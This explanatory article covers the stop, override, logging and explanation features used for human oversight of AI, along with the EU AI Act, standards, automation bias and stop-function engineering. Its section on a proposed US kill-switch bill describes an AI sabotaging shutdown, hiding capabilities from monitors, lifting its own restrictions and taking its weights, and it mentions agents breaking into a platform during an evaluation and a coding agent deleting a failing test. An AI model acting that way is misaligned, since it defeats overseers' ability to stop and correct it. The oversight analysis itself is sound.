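# Stop functions, overrides, audit logs and explanations built into AI systems for human oversight

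## What are stop, override, logging and explanation features for?

Human oversight of an AI system means people watch what the system does and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals use AI to look for bleeding on brain scans, employers use it to sort applicants, and shops use it to answer customers. In each case, somebody has to supervise the system using the features its designers built in. Four common features are a way to stop the system, a way to overrule one of its decisions, a record of what it did, and an explanation of its output. The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems.

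In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues divide oversight into monitoring and intervening, and judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Logs and explanations help people monitor, while overrides and stops let them intervene. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, includes all four features in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It lists override buttons that staff can easily reach, "stop-the-line" authority to halt a whole system, plain-language reasons for decisions, and logs that auditors sample.

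### The four features in a refund agent

An online clothing shop might use an AI agent to handle refund requests. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example to run code or send messages. This one reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks it against the returns policy, and then pays the refund, refuses it or asks for a photograph. Each request the agent makes to the shop's software is a tool call. An employee in the returns department supervises the agent.

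A customer wants €180 back for a coat that arrived 41 days ago, and the agent proposes to refuse. Beside the proposal, the employee's screen lists the delivery date, the shop's thirty-day limit and the absence of any reported fault. That list is an explanation, and the part of the screen that shows it is the explanation interface. The explanation is useful at this point because the employee can still decide either way. She opens the customer's photograph, sees a seam coming apart, and pays the refund because the thirty-day limit does not apply to faulty goods. Her decision is an override, which means that a person rejects, changes or reverses a particular output or action of the system. The override affects only this refund, so the agent will probably refuse the next torn coat too unless somebody changes its instructions.

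On Friday evening the courier's data feed breaks, and every parcel of the past month appears as undelivered. The agent begins to pay everyone who asks. Overriding the payments one at a time is hopeless, so the employee needs a stop function, a control that ends the system's operation, or at least a pause, which is a stop from which the system can resume. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a stop function sold by Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. The shop wants to halt the agent. But if the stop takes effect after the agent pays a customer and before the payment is noted in the order file, the agent may pay the same customer again on Monday. Engineers call the condition in which a stopped system does no further harm a safe state, and switching off the power does not always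 produce one.

On Monday the shop's accountant has to work out who received money by mistake. She uses the audit log, a time-ordered record of the system's events that the shop keeps so that people can later find out what happened. An explanation or a stop can't help her now. Customers who dispute a clawback will also need the log, as will the developer who wants to know why a month of missing parcels didn't trigger a warning.

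The timing is not always this neat. The accountant's clawbacks, for example, are overrides made three days late. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight acts on single outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, developers look at behaviour over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. A manager who finds in a month of logs that the agent refuses customers with poor English more often than others may well stop it, though she could not have seen the pattern in any single refusal.

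### What each feature needs from the others

Gaube and colleagues argue that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when to act and have the control to do so. Without a live view of payments on Friday evening, the employee won't know to press the stop button until the bank calls, and without the button, she can't stop the payments she sees. Gaube and colleagues also warn against oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

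Other dependencies are easier to miss. If a stop also kills the program writing the log, the minutes that investigators most want to see go unrecorded. If the log leaves out overrides, the shop can't see which of the agent's refusals staff keep reversing, and it loses its easiest way to learn what the agent gets wrong. The EDPS checklist therefore includes recording and analysing every override.

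Software features can provide only some of what an overseer needs. Sterz and colleagues proposed four conditions for an effective overseer, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes as the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control (not being exhausted or drunk, for instance), and the motivation to do the job properly. Good features supply the means and much of the knowledge, but they do little for motivation. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records and sent people debt notices. Staff could in theory overrule the notices, but management rewarded volume, and many employees processed them without proper review.

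### Who supervises, and how closely

The employee in the returns department is the operator, the person who supervises the system while it runs. EU law adds two roles: the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Here a software company is the provider and the shop is the deployer, though a shop that builds and uses its own agent would in practice do both jobs. The provider largely decides whether a stop button exists, while the deployer decides whether anyone has time and permission to press it. A deployer may also have to pay for the system's mistakes. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, which *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare within 90 days after his flight.

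The shop can arrange the operator's work in two basic ways. It can set up an approval gate, where each refund waits until a person, or a program standing in for one, allows it. Or it can let the agent pay refunds on its own while the operator watches and interrupts when something looks wrong. People in the field call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop". *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) lists both among the traditional oversight models, along with "human in command".

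Gates catch mistakes before the money leaves, but approving 600 requests a day at thirty seconds each takes five hours, and thirty seconds is little time to examine a coat. Watching takes far less time, but some wrong payments go out before anyone reacts. A sensible shop would probably use both, for example with a gate only for refunds above €100. People also sometimes shift from approving to watching. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users of the coding agent approve fewer single steps and interrupt more often.

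### Emergency stops, flight recorders and the ironies of automation

Most of these features are older than AI. Factory machines, for example, have long had emergency stops. An ordinary shutdown turns a machine off in the proper order to avoid damaging it. An emergency stop halts everything as fast as possible, even if that ruins the equipment, and a panicked worker or a bystander must be able to use it. Safety engineers treat it as a complement to guards and interlocks, which prevent injury automatically, while an emergency stop works only after a person has noticed the danger.

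The best-known forerunner of the audit log is the flight recorder, which the Australian scientist David Warren invented. It stores dozens of measurements several times a second, along with cockpit sounds, in a housing that can survive a severe crash. Investigators use these recordings afterwards to work out what happened, though the recorder does nothing to help the people on board.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what goes wrong with the human part. It looked mainly at process plants, with examples from flight decks. Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which usually means monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Automation itself makes people worse at both tasks.

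Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and a sense of what the process is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that sense. Someone called in by an alarm doesn't have that time, and needs more skill than usual because the situation is abnormal. The refund shop has a mild version of this problem. An employee who spent years handling returns by hand knows about seams and faulty goods, but a successor who has only watched the agent may not.

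Bainbridge also cited vigilance studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but somebody then has to notice when an alarm fails. One old remedy for inattention was to make operators write a log by hand, but she observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A harder problem is that the plant installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, so the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. She concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task".

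She advised making shutdown automatic where it is simple and causes little loss. That applies to a refund agent, whose customers can wait until morning, but not to an aircraft in flight. She added that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get so little practice. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) revisited her list nearly three decades later, and the EDPS was still quoting the "impossible task" passage in 2025.

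Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined four terms for how people deal with automation. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much. Disuse is neglecting it, often because of false alarms. Abuse is the automation of functions by designers and managers without regard for the effect on human performance, which leaves the operator with whatever tasks remain. Lee and See (2004) give examples of misuse and disuse in *Trust in Automation*. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

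Parasuraman and Riley trace many false alarms to designers who ignore how rare the event they want to detect is. Suppose one refund request in a thousand is fraudulent, and a warning system flags every fraudulent request but also 5% of honest ones. Staff will see about fifty false warnings for every true one, and will probably stop reading them.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads people to overlook problems because the machine did not flag them (errors of omission) and to follow wrong instructions despite better evidence (errors of commission).

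Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty students used a simplified flight simulator, tracking a target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended actions, and they knew that the aid could fail but the gauges never did. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. On average, students with the aid overlooked 2.44 of the six events it missed, while students without an aid overlooked 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct readings were on the same screen.

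The aided students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at roughly 82% when it was 94%. Too much trust therefore does not explain why they followed it.

Yet they did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. By the report's scoring, they gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about six on the twelve where it failed. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how serious the failures are. If a shop saw the same pattern, and each agent mistake its staff missed cost more than twice as much as a routine mistake, the shop would be better off without the agent.

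Students in a laboratory have little at stake, so the exact rates may not carry over to real work. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found that both beginners and experts grow complacent about an automated task when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not eliminate this complacency.

### Four tests

Evidence about any of these features can address four different questions: whether the feature exists, whether it works, whether people use it, and whether using it improves the outcome.

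Looking at the refund agent's screen shows whether a feature exists. Finding out whether it works takes a trial, such as pressing stop and checking whether payments cease, or comparing the log with the bank statement. A feature can pass both checks and still be hard for people to use in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support, and advisors were allowed to change the category. The EDPS reports that the advisors had excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to change a category, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

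The EDPS checklist suggests tracking how often staff override the system and how many errors they detect. An override rate near zero could mean that the system works very well or that the operator has stopped looking. One way to tell the difference is to plant known errors and see who catches them, which the checklist also recommends where it can be done without harming operators or the public. Bainbridge warned in 1983 against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it.

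The fourth test is the hardest to pass. Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* describes a study of a customer-service agent that handed difficult chats to human staff. The staff took a little longer but preserved the quality of service when the agent had reached its technical limits, while stepping in sometimes didn't help if the customer was already angry.

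## What do laws and standards require?

The EU's AI Act has rules for all four features, but they apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, school admissions and biometric identification. Annex I covers AI in products, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, that already have to meet EU safety rules. The refund agent falls under neither annex, so these rules don't require the shop to give it a stop button or a log. This section therefore uses the example of a program that ranks job applicants, which falls under Annex III.

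In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved deadlines and reduced paperwork. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an edition of the full text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks the changes. But the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official page for the article on human oversight, shows no amendments to that article.

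### What the provider must build

Article 12 requires the provider to design the ranking program so that it records events automatically throughout its life. The log must cover events that help people identify dangerous situations or substantial modifications, follow the product after its sale, and monitor its daily operation. The provider decides which events those are, because the Act gives a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database used, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who checked the result. Article 12 does not expressly require the provider to record that a recruiter overruled a ranking.

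Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. They must keep technical documentation for ten years, and a national authority can demand both the logs and the documentation.

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, and to supply instructions for use. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances in which it could endanger people's health, safety or rights, the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. They must also describe the system's technical ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". A ranking program that shows only a score could arguably comply, as long as recruiters can make sense of the score from the instructions.

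The stop button and the override are in Article 14. It requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible", specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
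- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border control, migration and asylum uses on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

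Several phrases in Article 14 of the EU AI Act leave the provider room for interpretation. Staff need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Under the last item, they must be able to intervene "or" interrupt the system, so a provider could argue that a ranking program needs no general stop if a recruiter can hold back its rankings one by one. The Act doesn't define a safe state, which for the ranking program might mean only that no rejection letters go out. The duty on automation bias is even weaker, because staff only have to be able to remain aware of the bias. The students in Skitka's flight simulator knew that their automated aid could fail, but this did not protect them from automation bias.

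VDE, the German electrical engineering association, interprets the Act more strictly in its guidance *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), saying that providers must build in constraints that the system itself cannot override. That wording comes from the Act's preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles but creates no duties itself.

### What the deployer must do

The employer that buys the ranking program is the deployer. Article 26 requires it to follow the instructions for use, monitor the program, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the employer has reason to think that the program endangers people's health, safety or rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and alert the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions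 about them.

The requirement of authority could have a practical effect, because a deployer that prohibited overrides, as some managers of Polish job centres did, would struggle to show that its staff had any authority. The other requirements are vaguer. Article 26 sets no limit on how many applicants a recruiter may review in an hour, and it leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources.

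Both the provider and the deployer must keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a hiring program runs on the provider's servers, the employer deploying it may control very few of the logs needed to monitor it. An applicant who sues for discrimination after eight months may find that both companies have lawfully deleted the record of her ranking.

An employer can also become a provider without intending to. Under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs would probably meet the last condition. It would then have to give its recruiters a log, instructions and a way to stop the system.

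Article 27 also requires public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight.

### Explanations for the people affected

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives job applicants a right to an explanation, in addition to the provisions in Articles 13 and 14 for staff who use the system. An applicant can demand an explanation if an employer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to Osborne Clarke's text, the deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 exempts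 critical infrastructure systems and applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant the same right.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already requires explanations for some decisions. It entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions, and the EU Court of Justice clarified what that means in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check found her insufficiently creditworthy. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every computing step would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret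 must show it to the authority or court, which then weighs the person's interests against the company's.

The GDPR right applies to decisions made solely by automated means, so a company could try to avoid it by adding a human reviewer. That doesn't always work, because the Court of Justice held in an earlier case, SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Article 86 of the AI Act covers more of these cases, since it applies even when a recruiter makes the final choice.

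### When the duties begin

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. The Omnibus postponed both, as confirmed by the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

| High-risk system | When the duties in Articles 12–14, 19 and 26 begin |
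|---|---|
| New system for an Annex III use, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| New system in an Annex I product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Older system for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Older component of the EU's own large IT systems, such as border databases | 31 December 2030 |
| Any other older system | Only after a significant change to its design |

Under the rule in the bottom row, a provider that launches its ranking program in November 2027 never has to add a stop function unless it significantly changes the design. Most software changes constantly, so providers and authorities will probably argue over which changes are significant.

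It is unclear whether anyone can yet use the right to an explanation in Article 86. The Omnibus postponed only the chapter with the duties of providers and deployers, and Article 86 is in a different one. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, a page that predates the Omnibus, gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date, and nothing in the amended text changes that date. But the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act, for deployers as well as providers. Read literally, it exempts every Annex III system now on the market, at least until the new date arrives and the system's design changes. On that reading, applicants have had the right since August 2026 but nobody can use it yet, though a court might well read the text more generously.

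The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit specific duties for products, including those on logs and oversight, where a product's own safety law protects people equally well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where these limits apply. Machinery now belongs to a group of products to which Article 14 doesn't directly apply, so the rules for a factory robot's emergency stop will come from machinery law.

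### The technical standards

Article 14 gives engineers very little technical detail. For example, it doesn't state how fast a system must stop or what an override button must do. Technical standards are meant to supply these details. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists logging, transparency and human oversight among the areas where it has asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, to write standards. Once the EU has accepted a standard and published its reference, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers can comply another way, but they have to show that it meets the requirements.

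EN 18229-1 was going to cover logging, transparency and human oversight, and VDE still described it that way in February 2026. By May its scope had been narrowed to logging, and human oversight now has its own draft, EN 18229-3.

The logging draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), sets requirements for deciding which events to log, and providers would have to reassess that choice continually. Other clauses cover storage, retention, privacy and log protection. The draft groups events by purpose, such as analysing hazardous situations or supporting the deployer's monitoring, in a structure that closely follows Article 12.

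The draft on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from the German standards body DIN, addresses practical problems more directly. Its table of contents lists clauses on how much time people have to react, cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and overload. It divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. It lists separate functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for the transition to a safe state. It also includes a clause on testing for automation bias, which could go beyond the awareness that Article 14 requires.

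The logging and oversight standards are both still drafts. CEN and CENELEC sent the logging draft to their members for comment in May 2026, warning that it "shall not be referred to as a European Standard". Germany's public consultation on the oversight draft ran until 7 October, according to DIN. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists EN 18229-1 as under development, while a companion standard on quality management, EN 18286, has already been published.

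CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that, as an exceptional and temporary measure, AI standards may skip the usual formal vote if the consultation goes well, which could speed up publication. The committee would then address the comments in the next version, so a flaw in the override clause could remain in the first official edition even if an engineer pointed it out this autumn.

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging, supplies much of the technical groundwork. According to its abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it provides common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events in AI systems. The European logging draft makes it a normative reference, so some or all of its content counts as part of the European requirements. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the European standard ties the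 technique described in the international one to the Act. National bodies voted on a draft of ISO/IEC 24970 between November 2025 and February 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, 2025). By June it had reached the final-draft stage, the last before publication, and StandICT.eu still lists it there.

A separate international document, ISO/IEC 42105, will offer guidance on human oversight. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists a draft from November 2025.

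### Why compliance with Article 14 is hard to test

An inspector can easily check whether a ranking program has an override button, but it is much harder to establish whether people can oversee the program effectively, as Article 14 requires. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches to testing compliance and describes the trade-off between them well. It is a position paper and reports no experiment.

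An auditor could assess human oversight with a checklist of statements such as "there is a stop button" or "the overseer has had adequate training". Checklists are inexpensive to use and familiar from other product rules, but a hiring program could pass every item even if the recruiter overseeing it approves whichever candidate it ranks first. A longer list doesn't solve the problem, because there is no natural end to the skills, working hours and job conditions it might include.

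The alternative is an experiment in which researchers record whether overseers notice bad outputs, step in when necessary and override the right decisions while working with the system for a set period. This measures the outcome the law is meant to produce, but it requires people trained in psychology or user studies, and a result from hiring may not apply to medicine. Somebody also has to decide whether to repeat the test after each software update or change of staff.

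Measuring how reliably a person catches a system's errors takes many test cases. Suppose an employer plants 20 wrong rankings in a recruiter's work and she catches 18. Her score is 90%, but with so few cases her true rate could plausibly be between about 68% and 99%. If she catches 180 out of 200, the range narrows to roughly 85% to 94%. But if only one ranking in fifty is a planted error, so that the test resembles ordinary work, she has to review 10,000 rankings to see 200 planted errors. Even then, the result holds only for that recruiter and that version of the program.

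Some requirements also have no correct answer to test against. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, so an auditor may be unable to tell whether the recruiter should have overruled a given ranking. Awareness of automation bias is a state of mind, and there is no agreement on how to measure it or how much is enough.

The paper warns that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that its form of oversight was the best possible. Small firms, meanwhile, can't tell whether they comply and may avoid AI altogether. The paper suggests combining checklists with experiments, using experiments where a checklist gives no clear result. That seems sensible, but it leaves open who decides that the result is unclear, and a company that passes every item on the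 checklist has little reason to volunteer for an experiment.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Article 14 gives the stop button to the people who use a system. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the companies that run the largest models to have one, and would let the government order them to use it. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July, the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The details below come from the 13 July text on Lieu's website.

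The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to any company that operates such a system, sells or gives others access to it, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial services are exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA, would update these definitions every year.

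Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring companies to be able to stop inference (running the model to produce output), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Companies would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them.

The U.S. House of Representatives text requires the Secretary, when writing the rule, to consider a graduated scheme for cases where there is a credible risk but no incident yet. The company could slow the system down, restrict access or computing power, disable a single capability, suspend the system or shut it down. It could also move whatever depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary does not have to adopt the scheme, and must also consider the danger that such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

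An emergency order needs a "covered incident", which can take four forms:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment, by the system, of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by lifting its own safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights without permission.

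A company under an order would have to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the telemetry (data on how the system has been running) as soon as practicable. Without both, investigators might be unable to reproduce what the model did. The company would also have to notify users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would then verify this through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review.

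The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force during that process. The request fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Penalties reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for breaches of the emergency provisions. Minor violations and technical defects don't count if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovery.

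A company that first works out how to shut down a widely used model during an emergency will probably do it slowly and badly, so the bill would require companies to prepare in advance. Because a company loses money for every hour the model is off, it also has a reason to delay, and the bill would let the government order a shutdown. The bill's graduated measures would give officials other options, since an official who can only order a total shutdown may hesitate to do so.

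One objection is that the definition of loss of control has no threshold of harm. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is pursuing a goal that nobody intended, and read literally, the definition would allow a shutdown order on that basis. The order has to be proportionate, but the government judges this first and the courts only afterwards. Another objection is that a mistaken shutdown could disrupt hospitals or banks that rely on the model.

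In other respects the bill may be too narrow. It excludes incidents during structured testing, so lawyers could dispute whether it covers an evaluation that affects the outside world, as the one at OpenAI did. Switching off a company's own servers doesn't stop copies of a model whose weights other people have already downloaded. It is also unclear whether the bill covers a model that a company uses only internally, since the definitions depend on outsiders having access. The duty to preserve evidence begins with the order, and some telemetry may be gone by then.

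The definition of loss of control looks like the most serious flaw, but Congress could fix it by adding a threshold of harm. No shutdown duty for developers can solve the problem of downloaded weights.

The official record shows the bill as introduced. It will lapse if it has not become law when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Unless Congress adds its provisions to a larger bill in the next few weeks, a member will have to introduce it again in the new Congress under a new number.

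### Weapons

The AI Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, covers autonomy in weapon systems and requires an interface with clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end it or seek further input from the operator. The directive goes further than Article 14 in demanding proof that the controls work, because it requires realistic testing before the military fields a system.

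### Evidence of use

None of these texts requires anyone to show that people use the features. Article 26 requires the employer to monitor its ranking program, which implies that somebody looks at it from time to time, but it doesn't require the employer to count how often recruiters overrule the program or, if they never do, to find out why. The logs for biometric identification must name the people who checked each match, but the names don't show how carefully they checked. The US bill provides for an audit only after the government has ordered a company to act, and it requires no drills before then. The draft European standard on human oversight includes testing for automation bias, but providers will be free to comply without following it.

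## How is a stop function built, and why do some fail to stop the system?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks for a stop button that brings a system to a halt in a safe state, but it leaves the engineering to the provider. Machine builders have more exact definitions to work with. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the power:

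- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors at once, and the machine comes to rest by itself.
- Category 1 keeps the power on to bring the machine to a controlled halt, and then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

A stop category describes how a machine comes to rest. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* explains that this is different from an emergency stop, for which the designer must still choose a category. According to the engineering article *Stop Categories*, the emergency-stop standard ISO 13850 allows only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops, as do IEC 60204-1 and its American counterpart. A Canadian standard also permits category 2. The usual objection to category 2 is that a powered motor can restart. wenglor's glossary entry *Stop Category* reserves category 2 for changes of operating mode.

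The choice between categories 0 and 1 depends on the machine. A heavy saw blade can spin for a long time after losing power, so using the motor to brake the blade before cutting the power protects the operator better. If a press is holding up a heavy tool, cutting the power may drop the tool unless a mechanical brake catches it. Schneider Electric therefore bases the choice on a risk assessment of each machine.

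### The same categories in software

These standards cover moving machinery, but each category has a rough counterpart in software. Killing a program outright resembles category 0. The program cannot clean up first, so it may leave a file half written or a payment unrecorded. The operating system can instead signal the program to exit, wait a few seconds and then kill it, which is closer to category 1. A pause resembles category 2, because the program stays in memory with its passwords and connections intact. An approval gate creates this kind of pause each time it waits for a person.

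It can be hard for a stop function to kill the right program. ConnectOnion's *Stop Is a Process-Tree Operation* (2026), by the developers of a framework for AI agents, describes a test in which an operator approved a command that only waited for 120 seconds, and then pressed Stop. The browser showed the command as interrupted, but the command and the program that had launched it were both still running on the computer. Pressing Stop had only made the framework ignore the command's result.

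The developers' repair follows the category 1 pattern. It puts each command and everything the command launches into one group, sends the whole group a request to end, and after a short grace period kills whatever is still running. The developers also changed their test so that it starts a real process, sends the stop and checks that the process no longer exists, because a test that checked only the screen would have passed even before the repair.

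### Choosing the safe state: the Cruise crash

A stop function also has to leave the system in the right condition. For the refund agent, that probably means that no new payments go out and the order file shows every payment already sent. For a car in traffic, the right condition can change from second to second.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, uses the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before stopping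 8.8 seconds after the impact.

Cruise's engineers had designed the pullover as a safety measure. The industry calls the goal of such a maneuver a "minimal risk condition", though Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Pulling over makes sense after a minor bump, since a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another collision.

In an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, the engineering firm Exponent found that the mistake occurred because the car's software misclassified the impact. Just before the collision, the car's laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, which triggered a pullover instead of the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed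 there, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge.

An automatic check for a different problem ended the manoeuvre. The woman's legs made one wheel turn out of step with the others, which the software registered as a fault, and the car began to stop 5.8 seconds after the impact. Koopman reports that without this check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds, by which time it was already moving.

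Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles that November. In Cruise's words, quoted by the US vehicle safety regulator NHTSA, the car could try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary". Koopman recommends that after any detected collision, a car wait briefly for remote staff and not move until its software has located everyone nearby, including anyone under the car. That would leave more taxis blocking the street, which San Francisco had already complained about, but the delay seems worth it. A rule of always staying put would also fail, for instance on a railway crossing. The safe state depends on facts that the car may get wrong, so designers have to specify what it should do when those facts are in doubt.

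### Five places to stop an AI agent

An AI agent working for a shop runs across several systems. A model, often on another company's servers, chooses the next step. A program run by the shop passes that choice to the tools, which contact banks, couriers and mail servers. A stop function can act at any of these points, but stopping the agent at only one of them leaves something else running.

| Where the stop acts | What it ends | What may keep running |
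|---|---|---|
| A message to the model | Further steps, if the model complies | Tool calls already under way |
| The program that runs the agent | New steps and new tool calls | Processes that earlier tool calls started |
| The gateway through which actions pass | Actions that reach it after the stop | The model's reasoning, and any tool that bypasses the gateway |
| The agent's credentials | Access to services that check them | Work on local files, and sessions that a service doesn't recheck |
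| The computers underneath | Everything on those machines | Copies elsewhere, and jobs that outside services have accepted |

Typing "stop" is the easiest method but also the weakest, because the model reads the message only when it takes its next step and nothing forces it to comply. Stopping the program that runs the agent avoids that problem. But according to the blog tianpan.co (2026), a stop must also halt the tools, which is harder than halting the model's output. The ConnectOnion test supports this.

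A gateway can refuse every payment while the agent keeps reading orders and adding to the computing bill. Withdrawing the agent's credentials, such as the key it uses to log in to the payment company, works even if the shop doesn't know where the agent is running, but it cuts off any other program that uses the same key. Switching off the computers stops the most activity at once, but it may destroy the agent's memory and the last entries of its log, and it can't recall a payment that the bank has accepted.

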